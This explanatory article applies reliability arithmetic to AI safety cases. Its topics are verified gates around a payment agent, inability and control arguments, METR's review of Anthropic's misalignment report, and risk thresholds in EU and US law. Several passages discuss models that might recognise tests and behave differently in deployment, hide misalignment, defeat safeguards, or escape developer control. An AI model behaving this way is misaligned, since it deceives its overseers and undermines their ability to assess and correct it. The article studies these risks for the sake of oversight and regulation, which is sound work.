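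A system is perfect in their sense if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Since nobody can be certain of this, they call the simple system "possibly perfect". They show that

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ *p* × *q*,

where *p* is the failure rate of the complicated system and *q* is the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The proof takes three steps:

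1. A perfect backup never fails, so the two systems can fail together only if the backup is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect backup, which is that it fails every time the main system does.
3. The backup either has a design fault or doesn't, whatever demand comes next. For someone who already knows *p*, learning that the fault exists gives no information about whether the main system will fail on this demand. The two probabilities therefore multiply.

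This reasoning doesn't work for two systems that both fail occasionally, because they tend to fail on the same hard cases.

For hazard A, a payment to an account that no person has approved, the AI model is the complicated system. The simple one is a small verified program, or gate, that checks the approved list before each payment. Suppose tests support a rate of 1 in 10,000 for invoices on which the model orders a payment to an unapproved account, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the gate has a flaw. The probability that such a payment goes through is then at most

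10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per invoice.

The formula of Ord and colleagues applies here too. The risk is zero if the gate is sound and at most the model's own failure rate if the gate is flawed.

At a million invoices a year, the bound allows an average of one wrong payment a year. That average combines a 99% chance that the gate is perfect and lets no wrong payments through with a 1% chance that it is flawed and could let through about 100 a year. A daily cap on payments, enforced by separate code, would therefore help more than insurance against one small loss a year.

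If a fraudster can always fool the model, *p* rises to 1 and the bound becomes 1%. The tests on the model then contribute nothing, and only the gate protects the company. The 1% is the chance that the gate has any flaw to exploit. If it has none, every forged invoice fails, so the bound doesn't grow with the number of attempts.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show how useful this property is over long periods. They consider a critical system in a car model that sells a million units, each making 300 trips a year for ten years, for a total of three billion trips. If the system fails only once in a billion trips, there is a 5% chance that the whole fleet avoids a failure. If engineers are instead 90% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, the chance is at least 90%, whatever the number of trips.

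A high probability of perfection doesn't limit how bad an imperfect system could be. The guidance software of the first Ariane 5 had a defect that was certain to destroy the rocket. Bertolino and Strigini therefore recommend realistic tests even when the tests can't establish the required reliability, since a single test can reveal that a system always fails. The company could test its gate in seconds by sending it a few thousand payments to accounts that aren't on the list.

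### What the multiplication assumes

The simple product depends on several conditions:

- Every payment passes through the gate.
- A perfect gate stops every payment to an unapproved account.
- Given the two numbers, a flaw in the gate doesn't make the model more likely to fail on the next invoice.
- The engineers' beliefs about the two numbers are also independent.

Criminals can break the third condition. If they discover a flaw in the gate, they will send more forged invoices, so the flaw will make the model fail more often. The company should then use *p* = 1 instead of the rate from its tests.

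The fourth condition is about the engineers. If they see the model fail in an unexpected way, they may wonder whether they misunderstood the task, and so whether they gave the gate the right rule. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term *C* for faults that would defeat both systems:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p* × *q*.

In their example, *C* is 10⁻⁵, *p* is 10⁻³ and *q* is 10⁻², so the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from shared faults. British assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, partly because some doubt of this kind always remains.

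With the same *C*, the invoice calculation gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, eleven times the simple product. Reducing the doubt about the gate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total by only 8%. The company would gain more by protecting the approved list, because someone who adds a false account to it gets past both the model and the gate. A *C* of 10⁻⁵ is probably too low for the list, given how easily recent AI models have broken into well-defended test networks.

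*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo) avoids the fourth condition in another way. Someone who is 95% sure that *p* is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that *q* is below 10⁻² can be at least 85% sure that the product is below 10⁻⁶. This calculation multiplies the two bounds and adds the 5% and 10% doubts, and it holds even if the two beliefs are closely connected. However, the percentages must be degrees of belief, which a test with no failures doesn't provide on its own.

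In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the idea of perfection by considering a "quasi-perfect" backup, which fails too rarely to matter in practice. This concept suits a program that is almost certainly correct but runs on hardware with a tiny error rate.

None of these calculations shows that the gate checks the right thing. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated a roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby note that the monitor did exactly what its designers required. They see little point in making a monitor almost certainly perfect if the property it checks is a poor sign of danger.

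The property suits hazard A because it matches the hazard almost word for word. It is a less reliable sign of fraud, so the gate will sometimes block honest suppliers. Here a false alarm causes only a delay and a phone call, but a gate that could shut down a hospital's computers would need much stronger evidence that it never acts by mistake.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

An invoice agent is an easy case because a simple gate can stop the worst payments. Developers of the most capable models, often called frontier AI, also have to consider whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or act against its developers' wishes, and no list of approved actions covers that. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and three co-authors proposed four types of argument for such models:

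- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody tried to stop it.
- **Control:** the measures around the model would prevent one.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers with a good record judge the model to be safe.

Marie Buhl and four co-authors published a broader outline the same year. It includes both inability arguments and arguments that address risk directly, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A direct argument would estimate how likely and how severe the harm is and compare the result with a limit. An inability argument avoids much of this estimation, because if a model can't do something that every route to the harm requires, nobody needs to know how often people would try.

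Researchers including some at the UK's AI Security Institute turned the inability argument into a safety case template for cyberattack risk. The developer lists ways the model could increase the risk of an attack, chooses test tasks that stand in for the skills involved, and shows that the model fails them. These steps depend on different kinds of support.

| Step | Example | Main support |
|---|---|---|
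| Decide how much harm is acceptable | No significant increase in damage from cyberattacks | Value judgement |
| List the ways the model could add to the harm | It finds software flaws for an unskilled criminal | Expert judgement |
| Choose tasks that stand in for real attacks | Find a planted flaw in a practice program | Expert judgement in support of a worst-case claim, that nobody who fails the task could succeed in a real attack |
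| Give the model the best tools and instructions available | Let it run code and try again after mistakes | Worst-case aim, which testers can only approximate |
| Run the tests and count successes | No successes in 300 attempts | Statistics |
| Conclude that the model adds no unacceptable risk | | Logic, if all the earlier steps hold |

Only one of the six steps is mainly statistical, and its result is weaker than it looks. By the rule of three, no successes in 300 independent attempts gives an upper limit of 1% on the success rate. At that rate, a criminal who can make 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. Even at a true rate of 0.1%, the criminal has a 63% chance of at least one success, and the model has a 74% chance of passing the test. The template therefore works best when the test tasks are much easier than real attacks, so that a model that fails them is far from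 dangerous.

Inability arguments also go out of date. The failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network would have supported an inability argument for that model, but not for its successors, which did break in. Once a model has the dangerous skill, its developer needs one of the other types of argument.

A trustworthiness argument claims that a model won't cause harm even if it could, which is harder to support with test statistics than a claim that it lacks the ability. A model that fails a task because it lacks the skill will also fail in real use, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in real use if it can distinguish the two. The developer therefore needs expert judgement about how training shapes a model's goals. A deference argument would need similar evidence about the advisers, and offers little protection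 if they share the model's faults.

Lee and colleagues describe other ways AI differs from the systems safety cases were invented for. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument becomes comparative, for example that the system does no worse than the process it replaces. Such a comparison can justify replacing the invoice clerks with an agent, but it can show a limit on the harm only if somebody has measured how often the clerks make mistakes.

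When a company rents a model, the supplier may change it without notice. Test results for the old version may then no longer apply, and *p* becomes unknown. The proof about the gate still holds, and so does the 1% bound that assumes the model always fails. A safety case that relies mainly on the gate is therefore easier to keep up to date than one that relies on the model's test record. Lee and colleagues propose software that adds new test and monitoring results to the safety case each time the system changes, which would at least show when the evidence no longer matches the product.

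### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues argue that much of the work on AI safety cases borrows the name from nuclear power and aviation but not the methods. They think this undermines the work's main justification, which is the success of safety cases in those industries. They note that an aerospace system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the aircraft didn't crash during testing.

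They also criticise the cyber template for supporting a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly with evidence, without arguing why that evidence is enough. This gap is serious because a system's failure on a test shows that it can't carry out an attack only if the attack requires the skill tested. Experts could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the attack requires that skill.

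Another problem is deciding what counts as a hazard. Clymer and co-authors define a catastrophe in terms of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once it could do that much harm, and who decides. In their approach, the developer looks for hazards from the start, eliminates those it can, reduces the rest and records who accepted the remaining risk. British regulators expect companies to reduce risks until the cost of reducing them further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

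That rule is hard to apply to the extinction of humanity. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity would appear to be infinite, in which case even a negligible probability would justify any expense. A developer would still need a limit on the probability, which the rule doesn't provide. Their sample case covers two hazards, a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model only pretending to share its developers' goals. Its evidence comes from published research, so it shows how to organise a safety case but not that any particular model would pass.

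Others doubt that companies should be writing safety cases yet. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. However, someone who must argue that a system is safe has a reason to look for supporting evidence, so it matters a great deal whether anyone independent is looking for evidence that it is unsafe.

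Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes the related complaint that the claims AI companies now publish are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence about whether people could lose control of AI, and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Her proposal would also improve safety cases, because their statistical steps can't be more reliable than the data behind them.

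### Are the numbers falsely precise?

The 1% doubt about the gate is a guess, so multiplying it by a measured failure rate gives an answer that looks more scientific than it is. Littlewood and Rushby admit that engineers have no experience assessing such probabilities, but consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software. A company could in principle use its record instead, but it would need 98 similar gates in a row without a flaw to have 99% confidence in the next one, according to the formula Littlewood and Strigini use for a developer's earlier products. Bertolino and Strigini see no special difficulty in this kind of inference, but note that nobody was collecting the statistics.

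There is also no agreed way to combine many such guesses. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in a whole safety argument and showed that these methods could give implausible results. They also found that the methods' supporters usually relied on worked examples rather than experiments or past cases. Even Barrett and colleagues' simple calculation for a seven-part argument depends on the parts being independent.

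These are good reasons not to treat a product of guesses as a measurement, but rough numbers can still be enough to refute a claim. Anyone who believes a risk is 10⁻⁹ must also believe that the chance the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of harm if it is, is no higher than 10⁻⁹. Few people would say that about their own work. Ord and colleagues also test their own method. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the original 10⁻⁹ should stand, the weighted average of the two answers is still about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original figure.

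Rough numbers can also be enough for a decision. Suppose experts put the chance of a flaw in the gate anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Suppose also that an attacker is certain to try, that success would cost the company $10 million, and that another review of the code would halve the chance of a flaw for $4,000. The review saves between $5,000 and $250,000 on average, so it is worth buying whichever estimate is right. But if the company's rule is to use the agent only when the chance is below 1%, the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, and calculating the product to more decimal places won't help.

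A safety case still depends on someone's estimate if a flaw is described as "very unlikely" instead of being given a probability, and readers may understand the phrase differently. Giving a range, with the reason for each end, is more honest than giving a single figure or a phrase.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows what such reasoning looks like for a frontier model. It covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the part on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as more formal than the other two. Anthropic builds that part from eight claims, most of them with a likelihood in words. Among them are that

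- models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities;
- severe misalignment that is present in all situations and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely";
- if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe;
- the company has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.

The last of these claims is about the model of the world, and it has the same role as *C* in the two-channel formula. If it is false, the conclusion may be wrong even if all the other claims are true.

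Anthropic supports the second claim with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed training to go wrong, the training of the current models, and tests of those models' behaviour. Alone, each argument supports at most the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely". If the arguments were independent, together they could support the conclusion that it is very unlikely. But a model that recognises tests could undermine both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones, so the four arguments together provide weaker evidence than four independent ones would.

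In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

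The reason a risk is low matters because capabilities change. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, a 0.1% chance that a misaligned model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The total risk is 0.004%. If the next model is certain to be capable enough, the risk rises a thousandfold to 4%, even though its alignment and safeguards are no worse. The same thing happens to the invoice agent when a fraudster learns to fool the model every time. In both cases, one small factor rises to 1, and the risk estimate then depends on the remaining factors, for which the evidence is weaker.

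Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Evidence that would look much the same whether the risk was high or low shouldn't change anyone's estimate of it by much. If 99% of safe models and 90% of misaligned ones would pass a set of tests, a pass lowers a 10% probability of misalignment only to 9.2%. Adding more tests of the same kind would do little to strengthen the safety case.

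METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during the company's checks. The internal version contained examples that the public one leaves out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and could not have discovered this from the text.

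METR had much more access when it reviewed Anthropic's claims about AI that automates research and development. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold by 15 July. Such a threshold is meant to prompt stronger precautions before the risk becomes high, so a developer that can't tell whether it has crossed one may rely for too long on the argument that its models' capabilities are limited.

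## What kind of guarantee do AI laws and company policies ask for?

Anthropic's early warning threshold depends on what its models can do, not on how likely they are to cause harm. Most AI laws and company policies work in a similar way. The EU's code of practice and the laws of California and New York mainly ask developers to test what a model can do, decide how much is too much, and document how they decided. They don't require proof that a model is safe or set a maximum probability of disaster.

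### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", such as helping with large cyberattacks. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

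A company that signs the code agrees to

1. identify each systemic risk and estimate its probability and severity;
2. define measurable tiers of capability for the main risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached;
3. explain how the tiers keep the risk acceptable;
4. add a safety margin;
5. go ahead only if it finds every risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

The code requires less than a probabilistic guarantee. Companies must estimate a probability, but they can do so in words, such as "unlikely", and they decide what is acceptable.

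The safety margin has to allow for tests that understate a model's abilities and for safeguards that people get around. If a tier begins at a score of 50% on a hacking test, and the company thinks better tools could add 15 points to a model's score, it might treat a model as having reached the tier at 35%.

The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which is the closest it comes to a worst-case requirement. The company must also name the kinds of attackers its security is meant to stop. Like the assumed braking limit in RSS, this choice determines which dangers the protection covers. The code mentions "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" only as one example of a safeguard a company might use.

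### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from certain causes, such as a model giving expert help with a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law sets numerical thresholds for an incident's severity but not for its probability.

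The company must publish a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and responds to the results. It must follow that framework and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A statement that turns out to be wrong is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. The law therefore requires honesty and a documented process, so a company could set its thresholds very high, say so openly and still comply.

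An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Critics doubt that the state can check even the documented process. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. It lists Illinois as a third state with such a law.

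New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. California requires a company to explain how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, while New York requires it to explain "in detail" how it "handles" them, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Large developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have filed a disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. This filing requirement does not depend on how dangerous the model is.

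The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, would have gone further by barring large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That standard isn't numerical either, but it would have given a court something to judge besides the company's own framework. An amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced that version.

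### Why companies use capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold.

| Threshold | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing operations used in training | The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
| Capability | What the model can do | The model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon |
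| Risk | How likely and how severe the harm is | The model raises the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack by more than one in a million |

By 2024 Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Each policy sets capability thresholds, and if a model crosses one, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds", but defined them by what a model could do. All three companies have since revised their policies.

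Companies prefer capability thresholds mainly because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A developer can test before release whether a model can find flaws in software. To estimate the risk, it would also need to know how many criminals will try to use the model, how skilled they are and how well their targets can defend themselves. There are few past incidents to learn from, and governments have intelligence about attackers that companies lack.

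A capability threshold combines test results with the worst-case assumption that somebody will misuse any dangerous ability, so, like an inability argument, it doesn't require an estimate of how many people would try to misuse it. Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring the likelihood of harm can make thresholds too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

Thresholds for different capabilities can also allow very different levels of risk. Suppose a company's hacking threshold allows a 1 in 100 yearly chance of disaster, while its weapons threshold allows 1 in 100,000. The company would probably save more lives by moving some of its safety staff from weapons to hacking, but it could not tell this from the thresholds alone.

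### The case for a limit on risk

A risk threshold would put both hazards on the same scale. Koessler and colleagues give several other reasons for having one. If a company sets its limit in advance, it can't wait for the results and then decide that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit also lets a regulator say how safe a model must be without prescribing safeguards that may soon be out of date. A report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI, 2025) adds that defining an unacceptable level forces people to decide how much risk they will take.

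Other industries have such limits, as aviation does for each class of failure. Koessler and colleagues collected examples from several of them.

| Activity | Harm | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public, per plant per year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths, per year | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
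| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths, per year | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹¹ |

Between the two figures, British regulators typically apply their rule about grossly disproportionate costs.

The British and Swiss limits for 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs against benefits systematically. So although the table shows that regulators can set such limits, it gives little guidance about the right one for AI.

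Many regulators also limit each person's risk of death to one in a million per year. That limit isn't enough for a technology that could harm everyone at once. Across 8 billion people, it would allow an average of 8,000 deaths a year, which is the same average as one disaster every thousand years that killed 8 million. Regulators therefore often set separate limits for accidents that kill many people.

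The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI reliably. A company also has a reason to produce a low estimate if a high one would stop a release. One remedy is to have different experts estimate different parts of the risk. For a biological attack, separate people could judge the attackers' chances of coming up with a plan, acquiring the organism, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. This makes it harder for anyone to steer the total towards a number they want, but errors can multiply. If each of the five experts gives half the true chance of success for their step, the combined estimate is 1/32 of the true value.

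Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. If risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly.

### From a yearly limit to a single deployment

Suppose a government decides that the chance of frontier AI causing a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 per year. British regulators consider the risk from transporting dangerous substances unacceptable above this level. To apply the limit to AI, the government has to divide it among models and their uses. The numbers of models and customers below are invented.

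| Limit applies to | Assumption | Maximum chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| All frontier AI | The government's choice | 1 in 10,000 |
| Each model | 50 models in use | 1 in 500,000 |
| Each deployment | 1,000 business customers per model | 1 in 500 million |

The division is safe even if the models don't fail independently, because the chance that at least one causes a disaster can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. But it may be stricter than necessary. If a flaw would make all 1,000 deployments of a model fail together in one disaster, each could have a 1 in 500,000 chance of failing, and the total chance would still be 1 in 500,000. For shared flaws like this, a limit per model makes more sense than one per deployment.

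The government also has to divide the limit among causes. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic gas and the blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same but simplified licensing. For AI, the government could give equal shares to weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and keep a fourth share for causes nobody has thought of. Each model could then add at most a 1 in 2 million chance per year of a disaster involving a weapon.

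A developer can't test for this directly. By the rule of three, it would need six million years of use without a disaster. It can instead break the risk into parts:

yearly risk ≈ groups that try × share that get past the safeguards × increase in each group's chance of success.

Suppose five groups a year would seriously try to use the model to build such a weapon, and that its help would raise each group's chance of causing a disaster by 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the model would add a risk of 0.5% a year, which is 10,000 times the limit. The developer then has two options:

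- **Strong safeguards:** they may let through at most one group in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 30,000 realistic test attacks without a success, and real attackers may still find a method that the testers missed.
- **Low capability:** if the model has no safeguards, its help may raise a group's chance of success by at most 1 in 10 million. No test can measure so small an increase, so in practice the model must give no noticeable help.

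The calculation shows how the second option, a capability threshold, is derived and how uncertain the result is. If experts estimate that there are between 0.5 and 50 groups a year, the safeguards can be allowed to let through at most 1 in 1,000 groups at the low estimate and 1 in 100,000 at the high estimate. If the government had chosen the Swiss limit, these limits would be 100,000 times stricter.

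### Who chooses the number, and who bears the risk?

Under the EU's code and the two state laws, the developer sets its own thresholds, even though it doesn't bear all of the risk. Suppose a company would earn $500 million from releasing a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad deal for society. But if the company is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose. Its own expected loss is only $100 million, so it gains from the release even if it has estimated the risk correctly.

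Airline passengers also bear a risk that someone else has set, but they choose to fly and benefit from the flight. An AI-assisted attack could kill people who have never used the model and live far from the developer's country. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limit on risk. But a national regulator answers only to its own citizens, and will find it hard to weigh benefits such as medical research against the chance of a disaster.

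For attacks that already happen without AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase in risk that a model causes. Whoever sets that limit has to define the baseline from which the increase is measured. A developer could argue that its model adds almost nothing, because criminals can already use a competitor's. If the developers of 50 models argued this way, each would report a negligible increase, although together their models might have made attacks much more common.

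### Who has to prove what?

Two laws that set the same limit can lead to opposite decisions if they put the burden of proof on different parties. Under the EU's code, a company may release a model only after finding its risks acceptable. The company must give regulators a detailed justification and describe the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company isn't supposed to release the model.

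A draft US bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, would put the burden of proof on the government. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that before blocking a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

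The draft's harm thresholds closely match those in California's law, but they define what the government has to prove rather than which risks a developer has to assess and report on, as they do in California.

| Rule | What it mainly asks for | Who sets the limit | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliner rules | Worst-case rule and numerical limits | Regulator | The manufacturer, that it meets them |
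| EU code | Capability tests, risk estimates and a documented process | Developer, with reasons | The developer, that the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Documented process with capability thresholds | Developer | The state, that the developer broke the rules |
| Company policies as of 2024 | Capability tests | Developer | The developer, to itself |
| Draft US bill, power to block | Evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | Congress | The government, in court |

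The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for AI. Suppose developers finish 100 models, of which 95 are safe and five are dangerous. Tests identify 40 of the safe ones and one of the dangerous ones, and are inconclusive for the other 59. If developers must prove safety, they can release 40 models and must withhold 55 safe ones. If the government must prove danger, developers can release 99, including four dangerous ones. Better tests would bring the two results closer together.

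METR's October review of Anthropic's models is a real example of unclear evidence. METR thought the risk was probably low but didn't think Anthropic had shown that it was. A strict regulator might have held back the models if Anthropic had to prove they were safe, but a court would have had no grounds to block them if the government had to prove they were dangerous.

The word "imminent" could make the government's task even harder. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A model could give a group the help it needs long before then, so blocking the model once an attack is imminent might achieve nothing. The developer also knows more about its model than the government does, and has less reason to look for evidence of danger if only the government needs it.

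The draft would rely partly on independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI objected that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. He argues that the draft might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

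Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of its draft bill that overrides some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics that the draft doesn't include everything the company would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

There are good reasons to make a government justify a ban. A regulator that can block a model without strong evidence may hold back useful medical research or favour one company over another. But a law could divide the burden of proof between the government and the developer. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer whose estimated risk exceeds a limit might have to notify the regulator, run more tests with outside evaluators or get permission to proceed. The government would then need only enough evidence to question a release,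 and the developer would have to respond to its concerns.
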